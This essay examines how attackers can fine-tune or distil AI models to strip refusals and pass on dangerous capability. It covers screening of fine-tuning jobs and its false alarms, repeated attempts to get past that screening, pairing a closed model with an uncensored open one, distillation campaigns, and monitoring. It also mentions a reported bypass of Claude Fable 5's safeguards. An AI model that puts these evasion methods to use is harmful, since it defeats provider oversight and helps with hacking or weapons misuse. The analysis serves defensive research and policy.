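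The supply is also not as good as "unlimited" suggests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj of 8,608 uncensored models, which complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests. The share that Zhan and colleagues had to discard, more than a third, also supports this.

On balance, the experiments suggest that in 2023 an uncensored model was convenient for an attacker but not necessary. It saved time and perhaps a few hundred dollars, and it gave the attacker privacy and a free choice of subject. It is reasonable to worry that better screening has since made those advantages decisive, but none of these experiments tested that.

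### An experiment that would decide the matter

A direct test would fine-tune one closed model many times and change only the source of the training data. Each file would have the same number of examples, cost about the same to make and concern the same subject, except for the benign files. All of them would go through the same screening. The researchers would then record how often each kind of file got through and how good the altered model's answers were on difficult questions with known answers. This gives a simple measure for each source:

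value of a source = share of its files that pass screening × average quality of the altered model's answers

The contribution of uncensored models is then the difference they make to the attacker's best option:

added contribution = highest value among all sources − highest value among the other sources

As an invented example, suppose that 40 percent of the files from an uncensored model pass and the altered model's answers then score 0.8 out of 1, for a value of 0.32 (0.4 × 0.8). If all the benign files pass but the answers score only 0.3, their value is 0.30. Provided no other source does better, the uncensored model adds just 0.02, even though its data produced much better answers. If the benign files led to answers scoring 0.1 and no other source did better, it would add 0.22. So neither a high success rate for the uncensored model nor a working substitute is enough on its own to settle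 the argument.

The test would also need a comparison with the uncensored model's own unaided answers, which the 2023 experiment lacked. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) include a baseline of this kind in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, where they train open models on closed models' answers. In their experiments, harmless data also worked less well than harmful data. To avoid dangerous material, a provider could first teach its model to refuse questions on an innocuous subject, such as school chemistry, and then see which data undid that training. The provider would have to run the test itself or give researchers special access, because outsiders cannot see why a file failed screening.

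Nobody appears to have published such a test. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) made the nearest recent comparison in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They trained copies of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, on the questions in Dolly, using either the original human answers or answers from other models. All the training data was ordinary. They then gave the copies harmful questions and had another model grade each answer separately for harmfulness and quality.

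Training on either human or model-written answers weakened refusals. Copies trained on model-written answers kept their quality, so their harmful answers were more likely to be usable than those from copies trained on human answers, which were often of low quality. The difference was clearest when the researchers added jailbreak prompts, which are designed to stop a model from refusing. Among the four versions of the smaller Llama, the one trained on answers from a single small model produced 36.3 percent of the answers that were both harmful and well written.

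That single small model was Llama 3.1 8B itself, so the copy was trained on the original model's answers. This seems to conflict with Fraser and colleagues, who found that such training did little damage. They probably got that result because they asked their harmful questions plainly. When Schaffelder and Gatt did the same, the copies trained on model-written answers also stayed mostly safe, and those trained on human answers did worst. The ranking of sources can therefore depend on how hard the tester tries to get a harmful answer.

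If these results carried over to harmful data, an attacker would have reason to use a model rather than a human writer as the source, for quality as well as speed. The results would not show that the model had to be open or uncensored. Schaffelder and Gatt used the closed models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash as sources, as well as open models, and did not choose any of them for a lack of refusals. Their files also never had to pass a provider's screening.

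## Screening fine-tuning data, and OpenAI's withdrawal of the service

Whether any of these sources of data helps an attacker depends on the provider's screening. The provider can check the customer's account, the training file, the tuned model and how the model is used. Each check also has some drawback for honest customers.

### What a provider can check

A provider can screen an uploaded file before training starts. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, runs each file through an automatic filter. If the filter finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails. Microsoft then tells the customer which categories of content it found, such as violence or self-harm, and doesn't charge for the job. Research has found limits to what a provider can learn by judging training examples one at a time.

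The provider can also test the tuned model before handing it over. OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, including threats, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it was. Microsoft runs a similar test. Testing can reveal damage that was not visible in the training file, but only after the provider has run the training.

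A customer can fail this test without uploading anything improper, because fine-tuning on ordinary data sometimes weakens a model's refusals. OpenAI suggests that such customers add training data aimed at the categories the model failed. A company that only wanted a model to sort invoices might therefore have to give it safety training too.

Checks can continue once the model is in use. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o in August 2024, it said it continuously ran automated safety tests on customers' models and monitored how customers used them. Monitoring can catch an attacker whose file and model both passed earlier checks, but it somewhat reduces everyone's privacy. OpenAI promised in the same announcement that customers would own their data and that it would not train other models on it, but a firm with confidential records might still object to a provider watching its requests.

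Before any of this, a provider can ask who a customer is and what the model is for, and can refuse people it does not want to serve. It may already make these checks for other purposes. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, verified organisations have been able to use some of Anthropic's Claude models for defensive security work with fewer restrictions since September 2026.

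Account checks cause delays, which probably affect small customers most. In June 2026 a developer posting as Dev_Team1 asked Google, in *Allowlist request*, for permission to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, for a real-time interview tool. The training file was ready. The reply was to contact a sales representative, "if you have one", or try another forum.

### False alarms

A filter for harmful text will also block people who need such text for good reasons. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described an organisation building a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Its training data had to include violent passages, so Azure's filter rejected the file. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the filters on models it deployed, but the training check still caused the job to fail.

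OpenAI's customers reported similar trouble in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*. One said OpenAI had blocked a public benchmark of political tweets that researchers use to train models to recognise a writer's stance. Another said the checks made it "effectively impossible" to train a model on moderation examples, although GPT-3.5 Turbo had caused no such problems. A third asked how anyone could know what to change if one political comment in a file of 1,000 examples set off the filter.

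Complaints about the test of the tuned model are different, because the customer may not know what went wrong. In May 2026 a customer posting as thomas11, in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, said that OpenAI had rejected a $500 job for "harassment". The training data was for a specialised programming language and, according to the customer, contained no negative words. OpenAI's automated support reportedly said OpenAI had not charged for the failed job. The customer had also spent a week trying to get new jobs past file validation.

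*Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* describes another customer who retrained GPT-4.1 mini with the same file and settings that had previously produced an acceptable model. The new model failed the safety evaluations. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, which suggests that the testing was at fault, not the customer's data.

These are customers' own accounts, so they show that false alarms occur but not how often. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured the false-alarm rate of one experimental detector, an AI agent that reviews a whole fine-tuning job before the customer receives the model. The agent detected 56.2 percent of harmful jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and only 60.1 percent at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

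The harmful jobs in this test were unusually hard to detect, since OpenAI's service had accepted all of them. A provider could expect to catch far more of the openly harmful files that an uncensored model writes. The false-alarm rate of 1 percent is uncertain, because Egler and colleagues ran only 100 audits of five harmless models, and one of those audits was mistaken. A large provider would need a much better estimate before using such an agent to reject customers' jobs.

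### Repeated attempts

The attacker has some advantages over the provider. They prepare the data offline, where nobody can see it, and can discard as much of it as they like. If the provider rejects a file, they can submit another. The provider has to judge every file correctly, because the attacker needs only one to get through.

The provider sees nothing until the attacker submits a file, but it then keeps the file and the records of the account that sent it. It can ban the account, and it can fix a weakness in its screening for all customers at once. If an attack succeeds, the provider can still withdraw the altered model, leaving the attacker with only the answers already collected.

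How much repetition helps can be worked out with invented numbers. Suppose that a provider catches 95 percent of harmful jobs and that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is then:

chance of success = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

An attacker who can make 20 attempts has a 64 percent chance of success, compared with about 10 percent for an attacker who can make only two. The argument for identity checks is that they limit the number of attempts. If the provider bans an account after each failure, an attacker who can open a new one in minutes can easily make 20 attempts, but even two may be difficult if each account needs a verified organisation behind it. To keep the chance of success over 20 attempts to about 10 percent through better detection alone, the provider would have to catch about 99.5 percent of harmful jobs.

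Limiting the number of attempts helps a provider much less when its detection is poor. At the 56.2 percent detection rate that Egler and colleagues measured on difficult jobs, an attacker who made two independent attempts would get at least one through 68 percent of the time.

Real attempts are not independent. If a filter always judges the same file the same way, an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it, and a provider that studies the first failed attempt may block the rest. But an attacker may also learn from failure, which makes rejection messages hard to design. Naming the category that failed helps an honest customer fix a file, but may also help an attacker. Not charging for rejected jobs is fair to customers, but it makes repeated attempts cheaper for everyone, including attackers.

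### Rare attacks among many honest jobs

A second calculation, also with invented numbers, concerns what a flag means. Suppose that customers submit 10,000 jobs and 10 are harmful. The provider catches 95 percent of the harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones:

harmful jobs flagged = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

honest jobs flagged = 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

share of flagged jobs that are harmful = 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

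So about ten out of eleven flagged jobs are harmless, even though the detector is right about 99 percent of the time. Harmless jobs are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are harmful jobs to catch. For half of the flagged jobs to be harmful, the provider would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about 0.1 percent.

Banning customers after one failure keeps the number of attempts low, but with these numbers the provider would ban about 100 honest customers along with nine or ten attackers. It could instead have employees review the 109 or so flagged jobs, which is a manageable number, but they would then be reading customers' confidential files, most of them harmless.

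OpenAI could also wait for a second flag before banning a customer. If every customer submitted two jobs and false alarms were random, about one honest customer and nine attackers would be flagged twice, so 90 percent of bans would be correct. But false alarms are probably not random. The customer with the $500 job complained that OpenAI had wrongly flagged earlier jobs several times. A customer whose data triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger another, so a second flag is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

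### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI began winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service on May 7, 2026, by closing it to new organisations. On July 2, it also cut off organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027. Tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the base models they were made from.

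That last promise soon came to mean little, because on October 14 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027, along with customers' tuned versions. A model trained on the last permitted day will therefore work for about eight days. OpenAI had already set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. Some developers may be able to keep a model running by paying for dedicated capacity, but they have to ask the sales team.

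OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, which Sawers (2026) quotes in part in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats" and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so it sees fewer uses that need fine-tuning. It does not give misuse as a reason in the quoted lines or in its public notices, so there is no good basis for calling the withdrawal a safety measure.

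Customers guessed at why OpenAI withdrew the service. One wrote in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* that OpenAI might be saving money, and another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, thought it was short of computing power.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, within limits. Laurie Voss, who heads developer relations at the software company Arize, wrote that fine-tuning was not "what the average AI engineer wants to do". Voss thought that a few specialised companies were training models more than ever, while everyone else had turned to improving the prompts, tools and tests around a model, which engineers together call a harness. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026), a commentary published days after the announcement, gives a reason to doubt that stronger models will meet every need. The large laboratories train their models for a handful of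 uses and for their own harnesses, which may make the models less adaptable elsewhere.

Whatever OpenAI's motive, the closure prevents an attacker whose organisation has been banned from returning with a new one, because new organisations cannot start fine-tuning. This sharply reduces the number of attempts in the first calculation. An attacker might still control or take over an existing customer's account.

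An attacker would also gain less from the attack than in 2023. The strongest model on OpenAI's list for supervised fine-tuning was GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. An attacker who wanted help with hacking would probably not need GPT-4.1, since the open model GLM-5.2 was only months behind the best closed models in AISI's tests.

### Fine-tuning other closed models

Other companies still offer fine-tuning, and some of their models are newer. By early December 2026, Google Cloud had made supervised fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google had released for general use only in September. It also offers a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini models, in which the customer supplies a way of scoring answers instead of a file of correct ones. Access to tuning seems to have widened since June, when the developer with the interview tool was asking for special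 permission.

Microsoft sells the most advanced fine-tuning of an OpenAI model available from these companies, but only to customers it approves. In May 2026 it moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from preview to what it calls gated general availability, meaning the service is ready for commercial use but customers must apply (Microsoft, 2026). Requiring approval limits how many accounts an attacker can use, so it fits the case for identity checks, although Microsoft presented the change mainly as a matter of reliability and compliance.

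Microsoft also kept GPT-4o available for longer than OpenAI did. In its February extension, Microsoft promised that customers who had begun by March 31 could train GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026 and run the tuned models until March 31, 2027, about eleven weeks after OpenAI's shutdown. It helped GPT-4.1 users less, since it planned, under a June schedule, to retire the standard GPT-4.1 models on October 14.

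Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offers models from several companies. Sawers correctly says that customers can still fine-tune Anthropic's Claude there, but in July 2026 AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku. The date in its name is March 2024, so it is far older than the Claude models that Anthropic sells for ordinary use. The newest of Amazon's own language models on the list is Nova 2 Lite.

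| Service | Closed language models open to fine-tuning | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers only, with no new jobs after January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5, by reinforcement fine-tuning | Microsoft must approve the customer |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generally available |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's Nova models up to Nova 2 Lite, and Claude 3 Haiku | Training in one US region for each model |

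None of the four services lists the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for fine-tuning. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6 models as replacements for those it is retiring, and Google was already offering Gemini 4 models when it opened Gemini 3.8 Flash to fine-tuning. Customers can therefore query much stronger models than they can fine-tune. This limits what an attacker could gain, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5 are recent enough that the quality of Google's and Microsoft's screening still matters.

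### What customers lose

As recently as 2025, in a guide for businesses that Sawers quotes, OpenAI compared an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit and fine-tuning to tailoring. When it launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o, it cited a programming assistant that the company Cosine had built on a tuned version of the model. The assistant scored 30.08 percent on a standard test of fixing software bugs, where the previous best was 19.27 percent. The example shows what tuning could once add, but it does not refute OpenAI's present view, because newer models start from a much higher level.

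Some customers say that prompts still do not replace fine-tuning. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one wrote that general models were never accurate enough for work in a particular profession. Another, who used a tuned GPT-4.1 to write a fictional character, found that neither prompts nor looking up background material gave the character a consistent personality. The developer who applied to Google needed a small model so that the interview tool could answer quickly, and had run out of ways to improve that model by prompting. A larger model that follows instructions better may be too slow for such a customer.

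The customers also lose the money and work they have already put in. They can reuse their training files elsewhere, but they have to train and test a replacement, which may behave differently even if trained on the same data.

Open models are an obvious alternative for anyone who has just had a tuned model withdrawn, and tuning one no longer takes much technical skill. Microsoft offers fine-tuning for open models such as Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b alongside its service for GPT models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers Llama models and GLM 4.7 Flash, and Bedrock offers several versions of Llama for fine-tuning.

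There appear to be no public figures on how many of OpenAI's customers have moved to open models. Those who only wanted a particular format or tone may do well enough with a newer GPT model and a good prompt, and those who want a fine-tuned closed model can try Google. Customers who need a small or specialised model and cannot risk losing it again have the strongest reason to choose open weights. If they train it on their own machines, no provider screens the data, which keeps harmless data from being mistaken for an attack but also lets other people train models for harm without a provider noticing.

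## Closed models' outputs as training data for open models

Someone who trains an open model on their own machine still needs data, and a closed model is often a good source of it. The closed model's provider sees only requests and answers, all of which may be harmless, and has no training file to inspect.

Here the closed model's answers make the open model, which already doesn't refuse, more capable. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, an open model's answers got GPT-4 to stop refusing things it could already do.

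### Safe models used together

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that two models that are each safe alone can be dangerous in combination. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. A strong closed model will do the difficult part because it is harmless, so an attacker doesn't have to get past the model's refusals. A weak open model can then do the harmful part.

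In one of their tests, the goal was a working program with a particular security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, never succeeded alone because it refused. Meta's Llama 2 70B usually agreed to try but succeeded at most 3.3 percent of the time. Together they succeeded in 42.7 percent of 300 cases. Dividing the task but giving both parts to the same model barely helped, so the gain came from combining the models.

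The size of the gain depended on the open model. With help from Claude 3 Opus, Mistral 7B rose from 24.3 to 49.7 percent, but the larger Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25.3 to 31.3 percent. GPT-4 graded the programs and no security specialist checked them, so small differences are unreliable, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3 to 43 percent.

An attacker who works this way needs the closed model for every new task, so the provider can still cut off their access. Training the open model on the closed model's answers removes that dependence.

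### Training on harmless answers

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested this in January 2026. They asked closed models harmless questions in a scientific field that also has dangerous uses, fine-tuned open models on the answers, and then gave the open models eight dangerous tasks from the same field. The open models were uncensored versions of Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B from Hugging Face. The closed model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet unless stated otherwise.

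The researchers measured how far the training moved each open model towards the closed one:

gap recovered = (tuned open model's score − original open model's score) / (closed model's score − original open model's score)

For example, if the open model scored 2 before training and 3.6 after, and the closed model scored 6, the training would have recovered 1.6 points of the 4-point gap, or 40 percent. The closed model's score came from a version without working refusals, because the normal version would have declined the tasks.

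Llama 3.3 70B recovered the most, 38.8 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B the least, 24.7 percent. To find out whether the closed model was responsible, the researchers repeated the training, once with questions and answers each open model had written itself and once with textbooks in the field. Neither source helped much, and in some cases the model got worse.

The comparison with the model's own answers is convincing, because only the author of the training data changed. The textbook comparison is weaker because it also changed the content and format. The books covered school and undergraduate material, and the models were trained on them as continuous text rather than as questions and answers. Neither comparison used a strong open model as the teacher, which is the alternative that matters most now. If the best open models trail the closed ones by only months in this field, as AISI found in hacking,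 an attacker could get similar answers from an open model, with no provider monitoring the requests.

One wrong detail can ruin a whole procedure in this field, so an answer can improve a great deal and still be useless. The recovered gap of 38.8 percent is therefore not the share of tasks that Llama could complete. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the answers by comparing them with reference answers, and it detected only about half of the mistakes that the researchers planted as a check. Human experts agreed with its preferences 88 percent of the time, but they would have agreed 72 percent of the time with a rule that always preferred the longer answer, so Kaunismaa and colleagues kept the answers to similar lengths.

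Llama's gain from training on a closed model's answers rose with each newer, stronger model the researchers tried from Anthropic and from OpenAI. With answers from Claude 4 Opus, Llama closed 71.1 percent of its gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the older model the researchers still used as the benchmark. More training data helped on some tasks up to the largest set of 10,000 examples, while on others the benefit levelled off at 500.

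This is a problem for anyone who tests an open model before publishing it. The same model, Llama 3.3 70B, became more dangerous when it was trained on answers from a better closed model. Meta could not have tested it with answers from Claude 4 Opus, which did not exist when Meta released it. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that developers of open models allow for future closed models in their tests, which means estimating how good those models will be.

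Llama recovered 50.9 percent of the gap when trained on harmful answers, compared with 33.7 percent when trained on a matching set of harmless ones. A provider whose safeguards blocked every harmful answer and allowed every harmless one would have cut the attacker's gain by about a third. But harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus improved Llama more than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so using the newer model was enough to cancel the benefit of the safeguards.

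### What a provider can do about harmless requests

A filter that lets these answers through is working correctly. Each answer is harmless, and most people who ask such questions are presumably students or scientists. The danger comes from training a particular open model on thousands of these answers. The provider cannot detect that danger from any single answer, and may not be able to detect it from the whole collection, because it does not know which model the attacker will train.

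A provider can make the filter stricter, but it will then refuse more harmless questions from honest users. Kaunismaa and colleagues tried a version of Claude with strong filters for this field, and it refused 99.92 percent of their harmless questions, including very basic ones. Even so, the filters gave almost no protection in this case. The researchers still found enough harmless questions that the model would answer, and training on those answers recovered 49.0 percent of the gap, compared with 47.2 percent for a similar model without the filters.

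Encouragingly for providers, harmless answers helped much less when they came from a different part of the same science, recovering less than 12 percent of the gap. A provider might therefore be able to restrict detailed help in one narrow field without restricting science in general. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest vetted access, or identity checks like those banks make. A qualified researcher could still get answers, but a student or small company without the right documents might not.

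Identity checks also fail against people with money and patience. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a trade that gives people in China access to American models despite a ban. Sellers forge identity documents, and when that fails they recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person. Their customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, so a stricter check would also shut out many people who are not attackers.

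Providers can also look at many requests together. Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. That averages about 27 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could match. One such account might not attract attention, but thousands asking variations of the same question would. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic describes tools that look for such coordination and says it shares what it finds with other laboratories and cloud companies.

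Monitoring of this kind still produces many false alarms. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that connects evidence across conversations, using simulated hacking campaigns. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 85 percent of the campaigns and wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor wrongly flagged 9 percent when it caught as many campaigns. At the lower rate, a monitor would still flag about four harmless conversations for each harmful one in the traffic. Harmless science questions would probably be harder to sort than hacking conversations, because there may be no harmful conversation to find. Customers would also lose some privacy.

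A provider can also change its answers so that they are less useful for training. This risks giving honest customers worse answers, and *DistillGuard* (2026) found that defences of this type were generally not enough to prevent distillation. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, warn that a defence can look effective only because its designers assumed a limited attacker. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's text, can help a company prove later that someone trained on its answers, but they do not stop the training, as *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out. Such proof may be enough for a lawsuit, but it is little use against a dangerous open model that people have already downloaded.

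### The distillation dispute of 2026

Most of these defences were meant to stop commercial rivals. American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models since at least early 2025, when David Sacks, a White House adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its models. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, accused groups based mostly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

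On July 22 Kratsios made a more specific accusation, writing that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's recently released Fable model to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best closed ones in Moonshot's own tests. Moonshot had allegedly built an internal system that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Kratsios did not explain the government's basis for these claims, and Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment.

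The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further in a joint advisory on September 8, naming six companies and saying distillation was "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they developed AI. The table combines Anthropic's counts with the agencies' claims, as reported in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

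| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | The agencies' claims |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Extracted step-by-step reasoning and other training data |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
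| StepFun | No count | Took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | No count | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but stopped short of saying that Beijing ordered them. They advised American companies to watch for unusual accounts and traffic, share intelligence, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected to altering answers, because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse ones and have no way of knowing.

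Chinese officials have both rejected the accusations and defended the practice. DW reports that Beijing called the accusations baseless and the American threats of sanctions and bans "technological bullying". *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reports that officials were milder in private talks in Chengdu in July, where they told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. This account comes from an American official, and neither government responded to Reuters.

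Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that researchers described distillation openly. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to train Qwen2.5-72B. The team warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

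American companies defend distillation too. On July 24, Google, OpenAI and many others joined Microsoft in publishing its open letter in support of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They called distillation "a widely used technique for model improvement, evaluation, and validation" and part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. They accepted that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models were a real concern, but wanted targeted legal and commercial measures instead of broad restrictions on the technique.

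Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, replied within days that it agreed with it on this point. It also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. It argued that distillation takes much less computing than training a model from scratch, so it helps Chinese developers partly make up for the advanced chips they can't get because of American export controls. Anthropic considered the backing of an authoritarian state far more important than whether the resulting models had open weights.

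The two sides of the American argument agree more than they seem to. Kratsios himself said that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role", and the three agencies also called the technique legitimate and useful (gHale, *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The two sides disagree about what makes it illegitimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls distillation authorised when it happens within a company or under a permissive licence, and adversarial when it is covert and typically breaks the developer's terms (*Issue Brief*, 2026). The letter's signatories objected to "unlawful" extraction, which doesn't settle what counts as illegitimate. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' answers to build competitors, but distillation is not itself illegal, and breaking a company's terms is not necessarily theft.

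Critics also ask why companies that trained their models on other people's writing, mostly without permission or payment, should object when someone trains on their models' outputs. CyberScoop mentions several lawsuits over the companies' use of that writing. The criticism is a fair reply to a complaint about property, but it doesn't answer a complaint about safety, because the companies' past conduct doesn't affect how dangerous a model trained on their outputs is.

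It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies gained. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of Kimi's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources. Measuring the gain would require more than a count of exchanges. Moonshot would have to train a second copy of Kimi K3 without the American models' answers and compare the two, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did in their study, and no one else could train that copy.

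### Commercial copying and dangerous capability

Copying a model's commercial strengths and transferring a dangerous capability are different harms, although one collection of answers can do both. If Moonshot used Claude to make Kimi better at office work, Anthropic might lose customers, and a court or a trade measure could in principle compensate it. If someone uses harmless answers to make an uncensored model better at a dangerous task, the victims could be anyone, and the harm to them would not depend on whether the developer was Chinese or had broken any terms of use.

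Useful and harmful skills are hardest to separate in coding, because the skills that make a model good at finding and fixing bugs also help it attack software. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on exploiting software flaws and attacking a simulated company network, and the model did not refuse. It scored 32.2 percent on a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models with their safeguards off. It completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

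The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the weak score. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking, so anyone who trained on Claude's answers would get plenty of ordinary programming material but little of the most dangerous kind. That fits the finding that Llama learned more from harmful answers than from harmless ones. But Kimi K3 could also have scored badly because Moonshot had less computing power or cared less about hacking, and the test results don't show which explanation is right. If The Decoder is right, Anthropic's safeguards limited what Moonshot could copy, though Kimi K3 still learned enough somewhere to attack small, poorly defended networks.

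Anthropic also argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. But developers can add their own, and users can remove safety training from any open model, distilled or not. The danger distillation adds therefore comes from making models more capable.

The danger can also arise without open weights. Reuters examined more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026). An army does not need to publish such a system, so rules on releasing weights would not affect it, though limits on who can query American models might.

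The two activities also differ in scale. Kaunismaa and colleagues used about 5,000 answers in most of their experiments, while Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign, more than 5,000 times as many. The agencies told companies to look for very heavy traffic and for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. That advice suits a campaign like Alibaba's, but a few thousand harmless questions would probably go unnoticed. Vetting people who want detailed help in a narrow, dangerous field suits that risk better, though it would do little to protect Anthropic's business.

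## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two closed models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Nationality is a much cruder test than vetting each user. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The restrictions lasted 18 days. Graylin and Rosenwasser note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the United States had applied export controls to chips before, but never to an AI model.

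### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that block requests and answers that look like help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving cyber defenders early access. Anyone who got completely past Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have had much the same abilities as a Mythos 5 user.

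Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to bypass some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else, then described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Officials already had doubts about Anthropic. Some weeks earlier they had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications customer when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

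The two sides give different accounts of the hours before the order. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

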